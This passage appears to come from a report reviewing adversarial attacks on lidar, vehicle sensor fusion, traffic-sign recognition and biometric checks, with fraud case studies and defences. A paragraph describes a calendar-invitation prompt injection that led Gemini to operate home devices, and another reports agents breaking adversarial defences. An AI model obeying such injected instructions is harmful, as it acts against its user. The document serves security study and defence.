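A lidar sensor measures distance with light. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance d is:

d = c·t/2

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse. By repeating this measurement in many directions, it builds a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, called a point cloud, typically ten times a second. Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away (0.3 × 200 / 2, because the light travels there and back). If the sensor receives a false echo 100 nanoseconds earlier, it records a point at 15 metres instead.

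An attacker beside the road can send laser pulses that a lidar sensor mistakes for its own echoes. To fake a believable car, the attacker must know when the sensor fires and where it is pointing, because a timing error of 10 nanoseconds shifts a point by 1.5 metres. Many lidars follow a published scanning pattern, so the attacker can work this out without access to the car's software. An early demonstration added about 140 false points to a scan, later laser equipment added up to 4,200, and a 2025 method based on electromagnetic interference added 16,000. Sato and colleagues found that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking.

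The opposite attack removes points. The attacker sends rapid pulses at the sensor while it scans one direction. The pulses disrupt the true echoes, so the sensor records nothing and a car in that direction disappears from the point cloud.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) compared how nine detectors cope with both attacks. They used 195 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long, from a public dataset released by the robotaxi company Waymo. They either inserted phantom cars into these recordings or deleted the lidar points around a real car. The phantoms were built from the lidar points of real cars, had 500 to 1,000 points each, and stood at a fixed place on the road. The removal attack covered a sector 60 degrees wide. Each attack switched on and off about every three seconds. Most of the detectors used lidar alone, but LoGoNet also used camera images. The table shows six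 of the nine.

| Detector | Accuracy score without an attack | Phantom car accepted | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF, using 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, using 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Better detectors generally missed fewer hidden cars but accepted more phantoms. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method, in which developers paste cars from one recording into another to give the model more examples. A detector trained this way learns to accept pasted cars, including phantoms. To test this, they gave PHiM a memory of where objects had been. PHiM then missed slightly fewer hidden cars but accepted more phantoms in most tests.

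Combining several scans gave limited protection. A version of CenterPoint that combines four scans missed its target about 47% of the time when only the newest scan was false, and about 90% when all four were. When the newest scan was clean again, the rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three were still false. These detectors rely mainly on the latest scan, so an attacker gets an effect quickly but has to keep the attack going to maintain it.

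Some of the removal results are less impressive than they look. With a 20-degree sector, between 94% and 100% of targets disappeared, but that attack deletes every point on the target, so a detector without memory has nothing to find. The figures also count only the scans in which the simulated device fired, and a real device sometimes fails to fire when it should. The benchmark is a simulation based on measurements of real equipment, and it tests only the detector, so it does not show what a car would do next.

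### Making a car lose its place

Some vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with earlier ones and calculates how the car must have moved for the walls and kerbs to line up. This method is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Earlier attacks disrupted SLAM mainly in open places with few features. A street full of buildings gives the software so many correct matches that they can outweigh the errors from a false wall.

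*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by making the false wall move. The wall's errors all push the estimated position in the same direction, and they add up because the wall shifts between scans. The shift has to stay small enough for the software to accept the false points as matches. In simulations with a device at 100 places along each of three routes, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the older, stationary wall.

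The group then tried the attack indoors with real equipment and reported a success rate of nearly 100% against three SLAM programs. The target was a lidar and a motion sensor on a small mobile platform, not a road vehicle. Each percentage comes from running a program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values. These runs show that the programs failed consistently on those recordings, but not that 100 separate attacks would have worked.

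Nagata and colleagues expect the method to work less well against newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses, because the attacker cannot predict when to send a false echo. A car can also check the position it estimates from lidar against readings from its wheel and motion sensors, which laser light does not affect.

### What sensor fusion adds

Most autonomous vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar so that one sensor can compensate for another's mistakes. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data and then detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and another program compares the results.

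Fusion should expose many of the attacks above. A poster on the road has no height, so lidar would record a flat surface where the camera reports a car. A lidar phantom leaves an empty space in the camera image. But the car still has to decide which sensor to believe, and no simple rule protects against everything. Suppose that an attack on the camera works half the time and an independent attack on the lidar works 40% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

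| Rule | Chance of creating a false obstacle | Chance of hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if both sensors report an obstacle | 20% | 70% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 70% | 20% |

With the first rule, the attacker must deceive both sensors to create a phantom but needs to blind only one to hide a pedestrian. With the second, deceiving one sensor is enough to create a phantom, but hiding a pedestrian requires blinding both. Real systems weigh each sensor's confidence instead of applying a fixed rule, but they involve the same tradeoff between stopping for nothing and failing to stop.

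The *ATLAS* results suggest that adding a camera to lidar does not reliably prevent these attacks. In the hardest test, LoGoNet, which uses both sensors, mistook 37% of the phantom cars for real ones. This was more than the lidar-only CenterPoint did, although the attack had altered only the lidar data. Combining the two sensors also does little to protect against altered traffic signs, because only the camera can read them. A stored map with speed limits would be a better check.

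Coordinated attacks aim to make the readings from different sensors agree. The frustum attack exploits a camera's weakness, which is that it measures direction well but distance badly. The attacker adds false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car, so the camera still shows a car in that direction while the lidar data puts it at the wrong distance. Other researchers have designed solid objects that disturb several sensors at once, including some wrapped in metal foil that affected camera, lidar and radar.

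Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and sorted them into 20 attack methods. Only 15 of the studies included real-world tests. Only seven dealt with sensor fusion, and some of those attacked a single sensor. The reviewers found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack on one sensor without checking that it works.

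The review also proposes its own attack, which combines an infrared pattern for the camera with false points for the lidar. Khan, Islam and Hasan demonstrated it only in simulation. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added matching lidar points. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. In a companion paper, *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) repeated the experiment in 400 scenes and succeeded in 342 (85.5%).

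This is weak evidence about fusion. The detector in both papers was PointPillars, which the review elsewhere calls a lidar detector, so the false lidar points may have caused most of the effect. The simulation also assumes the attacker has solved the hard physical problems. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, and the two false signals would have to reach a moving car within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

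### Tests on cars that people can buy

Two early demonstrations on real cars used only stickers or tape. In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, put a few small stickers on the road. A Tesla's driver-assistance system mistook them for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera in Teslas from 2016 read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. Newer Teslas no longer used that camera.

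Each of these tests involved one manufacturer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers four vehicle models from best-selling brands in the United States, and estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. Using attacks from earlier research, the researchers calculated patterns on public models to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, printed them, and drove the cars past. The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model they tried. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack calculated on one model was tested on another.

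The other two combinations worked every time, so the 6.67% average across all 30 does not describe any actual car. Most of the cars were immune to these patterns, but someone who owned the right model and used the right pattern could reliably hide a sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a likely reason for the many failures. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, however long that takes. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds at each moment when the car could detect the sign, and let n be the number of such moments. If they are independent:

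- chance of hiding a real sign until the car has passed = s^n
- chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − s)^n

To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore deceive the car at every moment, just as a protester must deceive every camera. Creating a false sign takes only one success, like a thief unlocking a phone. If the attack has a 90% chance of working at each of 20 moments (s = 0.9), it hides a sign 12% of the time but almost always creates a false one. Even with s = 0.1, a false sign appears 88% of the time. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which worked in 84.8% of frames, would have only about a 4% chance of deceiving such a car at all 20 moments. Otherwise, the car would read "STOP" at least once and remember the sign.

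Neighbouring frames are not independent, so these percentages exaggerate the difference. But Wang, Xie and colleagues still measured a large difference when they took memory into account. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's internals.

Tests of the DiffSign posters confirm the other half of the prediction. Ma and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, drove two production cars past the posters ten times for each arrangement. A false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This is the strongest recent result on cars in use, but it covers only what the display showed. The group tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten trials. It never stopped for any of three earlier designs,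 although it recognised one of them, only at close range.

Memory thus protects drivers against missed signs but makes false signs persist longer. This tradeoff is probably good for safety at a junction, where missing a stop sign is worse than stopping unnecessarily. It is less favourable on a motorway, where a car that suddenly slows to 5 km/h may be hit from behind.

### Who would gain?

In the profit formula, a car differs from a bank account mainly in V, the value of a successful attack to the attacker, because a false stop sign transfers no money to anyone. But the number of targets can be very large at almost no extra cost, since a single poster affects every susceptible car that passes until someone takes it down.

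Insurance fraud is the most direct way to make money from a crash. A fraudster could try to hide their own car from a robotaxi's sensors so that the robotaxi hits it, and then claim for damage and injury. But the car would appear in the robotaxi's camera footage and be missing from its lidar data, which invites an investigation. Fraudsters already stage collisions with human drivers, who keep no such records.

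A thief might want to stop a driverless delivery van and empty it. The thief could make the van detect an obstacle that isn't there, but a real obstacle, such as a parked car or a dustbin, would also stop it and would work on every make of van in any weather.

Extortion fits the technology better because every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a pattern that makes one misread the road will probably work on the others. An operator might pay to avoid a sudden suspension of its service. But the extortionist would have to prove that the threat is real, and the demonstration would give the operator's engineers a sample to study. The operator can also change its software before it pays.

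Saboteurs and protesters want disruption for its own sake. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis run by Cruise and Waymo by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the same city set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people at protests in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. None of this required a pattern calculated to fool the car's software. The cones worked because the software is designed not to drive with an unexplained object in front of the car's sensors.

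These cases support the view that simpler sabotage makes optimised attacks unlikely. A cone can stop a robotaxi, and a stone dropped from a bridge can cause a crash. Lidar attacks are especially unattractive because they require special equipment, a clear line of sight and considerable knowledge of the sensor. None of the studies described above reports a criminal using an optimised sign, a road poster or a lidar device against a car in traffic. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the American road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure includes all reported crashes and doesn't show whether any involved an attack.

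The opposing view is that even rare successes are intolerable when lives are at stake. In an invented case, 5,000 cars of a susceptible model pass a poster each day and one in 10,000 brakes hard. A test with 100 cars would probably find nothing, but there would be an incident on the road every two days on average. Unlike a fraud that a bank can refund, a fatal collision can't be reversed. An attacker who causes one with a poster may also be harder to catch than someone who drops a stone from a bridge, because the poster looks like street art and the crash looks like a software fault.

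Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different attackers. The evidence on motives suggests that people with a grievance will keep using cones and fire, and a city that wants to protect robotaxis next year should plan for those. That evidence is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of a patient attacker who wants to crash a particular person's car and make it look like an accident. For that attacker, V may be very high, and the low chance of discovery justifies the extra effort. The attacker would also need only one vulnerable model, and could buy or rent the same car to practise on, as a phone thief can practise on a phone.

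Manufacturers have a reason to correct these errors even if no such attacker appears, because pictures of cars on lorries, hoardings and buses could also cause them. An ordinary photograph of a car made one detector report a vehicle in 45% of tests.

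## Do criminals use optimised inputs or simpler tricks?

A man opened accounts at ABN AMRO with altered selfies, and another allegedly swapped his face in live video in Murcia. As police and prosecutors have described them, neither case involved an input optimised against a model, although researchers have known how to make one for more than a decade. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the normal pattern. It says that attackers weigh expense and effort against benefits, and that simple tricks and educated guesses usually work, so few attackers have a reason to optimise inputs mathematically. The paper supports this with three case studies, all about spam or phishing rather than faces, fingerprints, voices or vehicles.

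### Spam, phishing pages and a contest

The first case study describes how Facebook fights spam. The company's software looks for signs of automation, then for a fake or stolen account, then for abnormal behaviour, and finally for forbidden content. The image classifiers that researchers like to attack are used mostly at the last stage, so an image optimised against them may never reach them. A spammer who is blocked also usually can't tell which stage was responsible. The case study explains why gradients would be of little use to a spammer, but it includes no data on what spammers tried. Its argument applies better to a bank's remote identity check, which has several stages, than to a phone lock, which shows each failure immediately.

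The phishing study comes closer to direct evidence. A phishing page imitates a real website to steal passwords, and a security company's detector used several image classifiers to look for things such as copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated websites. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, and then tried to work out what had caused the uncertain results. The attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo on 20 and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades.

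Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, since a blurred logo looks much the same whether someone guessed or calculated it. The study also covered only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed a well-optimised page, which the detector would classify as harmless with high confidence. The study is good evidence about attackers who partly fooled the detector, but much weaker evidence about those who fooled it completely.

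The third case study is a contest held in 2021. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that a page was phishing. Four teams beat every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors and attack those, but the ranking penalised queries, so they used their own expertise to rewrite the pages' code instead.

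The winning pair's attack used the fewest queries, but they made their last submission on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The contestant who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. Query count is therefore a poor measure of the time and skill an attack takes. The contest also shows that experts can defeat detectors without gradients. However, its scoring discouraged methods that use many queries, as optimisation often does, and most contestants were security enthusiasts rather than criminals.

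Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention economics. The figures cover research rather than crime, but they suggest that reports of optimised attacks are rare partly because the people best able to recognise one seldom examine the systems that criminals attack.

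### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris look at the same question from the defending company's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). Training a model to be robust, meaning resistant to adversarial perturbations, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as normal training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

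Their calculation assumes that every attack deceives an ordinary model, whereas a robust model errs on attacks only as often as it errs on anything else. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, h the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally good when:

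z = k·h·A / (1 − h + k·h)

If an attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, then k = 1 and z = h·A. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs (h = 0.01), the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If each attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to 8.7 points. With k still at 10, it falls below 0.1 points if only one input in 10,000 is an attack. The result depends heavily on h, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues set it by judgement, close to zero for white-box evasion and low or medium when the attacker knows less.

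They then examined eight supposedly real-world cases. Most came from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. The researchers left out cases that no other source described in detail and cases that relied on human effort alone, and added some prominent papers that claimed to describe practical attacks. Because this selection excludes many simple tricks, it can't be used to estimate how common they are. If anything, it should have made optimised attacks easier to find.

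Four of the eight cases concern faces or voices. Only one of them, the Shanghai tax fraud, was a crime in which somebody deceived a recogniser, and the group did it by animating photographs of strangers. Another was a leak of a face-recognition company's data and code, which could have helped a white-box attacker. The other two were experiments. Komkov and Petiushko put a sticker on a hat, and the second experiment played a sound while an impostor spoke. The sound attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone.

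Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies can manage the risk without robust models. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other firms build on. Robustness also helps when an attacker has already stolen the model or can extract it from a product. These exceptions cover many of the cases that matter for biometrics and vehicles, since banks check customers' faces, governments run border gates, and anyone can buy a phone or a car to take apart. Their suggestion that the tax office use fingerprints as a check that is harder to fool looks doubtful, because Indian police seized 2,500 cloned prints from a single gang.

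### What do the incident collections contain?

ATLAS labels each case study as either an exercise carried out by researchers or an incident. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it also grades attack techniques as "feasible" if they have worked in research, "demonstrated" if they have worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used them in a real incident.

Between April 2025 and the July 2026 edition, MITRE added 39 case studies to ATLAS (numbers 28 to 66). Most concern language models and AI agents. Two concern face checks, and none concerns fingerprint locks, voice recognition or vehicles. Two older entries also involve faces. One describes the Shanghai tax fraud (reproduced in PromptRiskDB as *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*), and the other describes a test by MITRE staff (reproduced there as *Face Identification System Evasion via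 Physical Countermeasures*).

| ATLAS case | Type | How the attackers deceived the system | Optimised input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax fraud | incident | generated video, fed in through a virtual camera | none described |
| MITRE's test of a commercial face identification service | exercise | physical attack meant to produce a chosen wrong identity | used adversarial machine learning methods |
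| Test of a mobile face check by iProov, a biometrics company | exercise | injected face swap | none described |
| Deepfake tool sold to fraudsters, reported in 2024 | incident | forged documents and generated selfie videos | none described |

Both incidents involved ordinary deepfakes, and the only attack that drew on adversarial machine learning was an exercise. The entry on the deepfake tool describes a product for sale, with no named victim. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, lists the same tool as "allegedly" helping people defraud cryptocurrency exchanges.

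The labels in these collections can mislead readers into concluding that criminals already use adversarial machine learning. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the tax fraud under "Adversarial Example", and a fact sheet from MITRE calls it an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million. Neither source describes an optimised input. The $77 million is also close to the face value of the false invoices, not to what the group earned. ATLAS likewise describes the phishing pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' study as adversarial examples, although it adds that the attackers changed the logos by hand.

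Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But a keyword search would miss a news story about rubber fingers that used neither term. The 39 ATLAS entries also omit India's fingerprint frauds. Collections that miss such well-documented crimes can't show how often any kind of attack happens, though they show what kinds of attack people have reported.

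ATLAS also includes a simpler way to control a voice assistant's functions, which needs only a calendar invitation rather than a laser or an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach put instructions in the invitation's title. Google's Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and an ordinary reply such as "Thanks" later triggered the instructions. Gemini could then operate the windows, boiler and lights in a connected home.

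### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026 fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, by deceiving its chairman. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, describes a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then used an AI copy of a senior lawyer's voice to confirm the request by phone. According to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), the chairman knew the lawyer and found the voice credible.

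He had his finance department send a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed something wrong and alerted other banks. Sky TG24 reports that more than €40 million was blocked in China and €13 million frozen in Portugal, which fits the roughly €53 million that Reuters says the bank recovered. The fraudsters converted about €36 million into cryptocurrency, and it is still missing. That is more than 100 times the total Indian banks reported for AePS and other Aadhaar frauds for the year to March 2026.

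The copied voice had to convince one person who expected to hear it, not a speaker verifier or a fake-speech detector. Deceiving the chairman was probably easier than fooling a voice login, and it gave the fraudsters access to far more money than a typical customer's login would have, because he could order the bank's own staff to make transfers. The case shows how much a criminal can steal without attacking a recogniser, though it doesn't show that the fraudsters considered and rejected such an attack.

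In 2025 fraudsters copied an Italian government minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered.

### Could optimised attacks be going unseen?

When a recogniser accepts an impostor, it logs a normal match, so nobody may ever discover the attack. This is equally true of optimised inputs and simple fakes. A large number of optimised attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed only if they are much harder to discover than simple ones.

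Suppose criminals succeed 1,000 times, 900 times with plain fakes and 100 times with optimised inputs (invented figures). If investigators discover 5% of each kind, they will find about 45 plain fakes and have only a 0.6% chance of finding no optimised inputs. If they discover just 0.5% of the optimised attacks, that chance rises to 61%. The known cases could then easily all be plain fakes, even though one successful attack in ten used an optimised input.

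For theft, such a large difference in discovery seems unlikely. A customer notices missing money regardless of how the thief got past the face check, and investigators follow the payments. The ABN AMRO scheme was discovered because a selfie did not fit the identity document, a mistake that someone using optimised selfies could also make. The objection is much stronger for dodging. When a person walks past a police camera unrecognised, the camera's operator has no loss to investigate. When a car brakes for a poster, people may also blame a software fault.

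Even victims who notice an attack may keep quiet. The Fideuram fraud did not become public until 25 September, about seven months after it began. The chairman resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time. Public collections can therefore miss very large crimes, although Milan prosecutors and banks in several countries knew about this one before the public did. Companies also have no obvious reason to report plain fakes but conceal optimised ones.

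Raff and colleagues accept that simple tricks may stop working as defences improve. They expect that an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in if a company strengthens everything else. So far, criminals seem to have replaced one simple trick with another, for example by injecting genuine video to get past a liveness check. This may change first with voice logins, because fake-speech detectors are good at catching plain synthetic recordings. Even there, most of the alterations that Kassis and Hengartner used were ordinary sound processing.

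### Are AI agents making optimisation cheap?

Optimised attacks have been expensive partly because they require rare skills. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying in 2022 that the expense lies in engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without recognisable marks, rather than in the optimisation itself. AI agents can now do much of that kind of programming.

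Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on messy research code. Models have become far better at programming since these March 2025 results, so 21% is best treated as a minimum for what agents can do now.

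In this test, "real" means code that researchers wrote for their defences, not a product in use. An agent attacking this code doesn't have to print a patch, hold it in front of a camera, pass a separate liveness check or stop after five failures. It can also study the defence's code, whereas a fraudster attacking a bank may not know which model the bank uses. The benchmark measures progress on the part of an attack that experts in adversarial machine learning do at a computer.

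In the profit formula, agents mainly reduce F, the cost of developing a method. In the earlier invented example, a refined attack that cost €20,000 to develop became more profitable than a simple trick at the 18th target. If an agent cut the development cost to €2,000, that would happen at the second target. Optimisation would then attract small gangs as well as large ones, if the attack still worked outside the computer. But AI has also made simple fakes such as live face swaps cheaper, so the gap between the two methods may be closing more slowly than the fall in F suggests.

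### What evidence would separate "not used" from "not seen"?

Most available figures cover failures and exposed crimes, so the most useful missing evidence is a random sample of accepted attempts. A bank could choose accepted applications at random and check each customer's identity again by another method. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits because they give an upper limit on the share of decisions that attackers have influenced. If an audit of n acceptances finds no optimised attack, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.1% for a sample of 3,000.

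The same rule gives a ceiling of about 3% for the 100 phishing pages, but this applies only to doubtful pages of that kind and assumes the researchers would have recognised an optimised page. An audit has the same difficulty, because it may identify an impostor without revealing how the impostor got in. To find out, the bank would need to keep the original image or recording and run it through several unrelated models. A good copy of the customer's face should match on most of them. An input optimised against one model may fail on the others, although some attacks transfer well enough to pass this test.

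A service's query records would help identify attackers who practise on the service itself. Someone who estimates a gradient by trial and error sends hundreds of nearly identical inputs, which honest customers are unlikely to do. If the records don't show this pattern, that is evidence against this method, but not against a transfer attack prepared on the attacker's own computer.

Apruzzese and colleagues remark that the only way to be completely certain is to ask the attacker. Seized equipment can be nearly as conclusive, because optimisation requires a copy of a model or a way to query one and usually leaves code and many rejected versions of the same image or sound. Dutch investigators found photographs and identity documents on the ABN AMRO defendant's phone, and Indian police found cast fingerprints. If police forces published what they found in many such cases, including whether they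 had looked for models and optimisation code, the absence of both would be much stronger evidence against optimisation than a lack of news stories.

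## What makes these attacks more expensive?

A defender can change every term in the profit formula. Defences can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) or allow fewer attempts (n). They can raise the cost of developing an attack (F) or reduce the number of targets that cost is spread across (N). They can also make a success less valuable (V) or make capture more likely (q). Research on adversarial perturbations has concentrated on lowering p by changing the model itself.

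### Attacking a model while it learns

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the right answer for each altered input they find. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the aim in roughly this form:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over d of loss(x + d, y) ], subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

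Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct answer for input x, and ε caps the change to any one pixel value. In the inner step, a program does the attacker's calculation, following the gradient to find the most damaging change. The outer step adjusts the weights so that this change does less damage.

The program that generates attacks for training may miss the most damaging change to an input, so a model can resist every attack used in training and still fail against a better one. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this criticism of all defences supported only by tests, not by proofs.

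RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on three sets of pictures.

| Picture set | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack | Best ordinary model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
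| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 steps of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 steps of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 steps of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the most studied of the three, the attacks still succeed against the best robust model on about a quarter of the pictures. That model also makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary model (6.4% against 0.5%). Part of this gap comes from differences in design. The average robust CIFAR-10 model is 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

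More computing power alone may not make image classifiers as good as people at recognizing attacked pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics cards of the time. People scored only about 90%, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer looked like its original label.

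### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. One method tracks ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny model computes 2a − b and answers "match" if the result is above zero. If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, the result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. No permitted change can bring the result down to zero, so the answer is certified.

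In a deep network, the program repeats this for every layer. The calculated ranges grow wider than the true ones, so the proof fails for many inputs whose classification no attack could change. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this makes it less accurate. For changes of up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, from a model that classifies only 54.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. They also tried to certify networks trained only with adversarial training, but could not prove any result for the first ten pictures within the 1,000-second time limit.

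Another method limits how fast the model's output can change. If moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the score by at most K, and the score is s above the decision boundary, no change smaller than s/K can alter the answer. With s = 0.6 and K = 2, the guarantee covers any change smaller than 0.3. Hu and colleagues extended this method to models with one to two billion weights. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers. Smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

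All these guarantees apply only within what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "the specified perturbation set", usually very small changes to many pixels. Physical attacks go far beyond it. Another common CIFAR-10 test limits the total change to a distance of 0.5, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.7, which is already over the limit. Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames covered 6.5% of the image, or more than 3,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

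Other attacks are outside the set. A mask replaces one face with another. An injected video may show the real customer, with no pixels altered. A laser aimed at a lidar adds or removes points, and one aimed at a smart speaker produces a normal voice command.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. If a liveness check accepts a picture of a good silicone mask, a certificate for that picture proves that the check will also accept slightly altered versions of it.

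Robust training is therefore most useful against attackers who can put slightly altered files directly into a system, as the organisers of the fingerprint contest LivDet2025 did. It raises F for those attackers and makes their changes easier to see. It does much less against the plain fakes used in most known crimes.

### Testing a liveness check on known fakes

Presentation attack detection is the defence against plain fakes, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard way to test it. A laboratory tries several types of fake on the system and has honest users try it too. For each type of fake, the laboratory calculates the attack error rate (the share of fakes passed as genuine). It also calculates the honest-user error rate (the share of honest attempts flagged as attacks).

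Suppose a laboratory makes 200 attempts with printed photographs, 200 with screens and 50 with silicone masks (invented figures). If the detector passes 2, 6 and 15 of them respectively, the attack error rates are 1%, 3% and 30%. The pooled rate for all 450 attempts is only 5.1%, but an attacker with a silicone mask gets past the detector 30% of the time. If the detector also flags 20 of 1,000 honest attempts, the honest-user error rate is 2%. If the face recogniser then matches 12 of the 15 mask attempts that passed to the intended victim, the whole system has accepted 12 of the 50 mask attempts, or 24%.

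ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test products and report the results, but it sets no pass mark. Certification schemes set their own, so a claim that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" gives little information without the results and a list of the fakes used.

Even a perfect test result is weak evidence that a detector will stop a new type of fake. If none of 150 attempts with one type of mask succeeds, the true success rate for that mask, made by that laboratory, is probably below 2%, but this limit doesn't apply to masks made from a different material. Even if a laboratory could draw ten types of fake at random from all possible types, and the detector stopped all ten, up to 26% of all types could still defeat it (at 95% confidence). Laboratories can't draw types at random because they can test only the ones they know, and criminals can look for a type that hasn't been tested.

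### NIST's test of face liveness software

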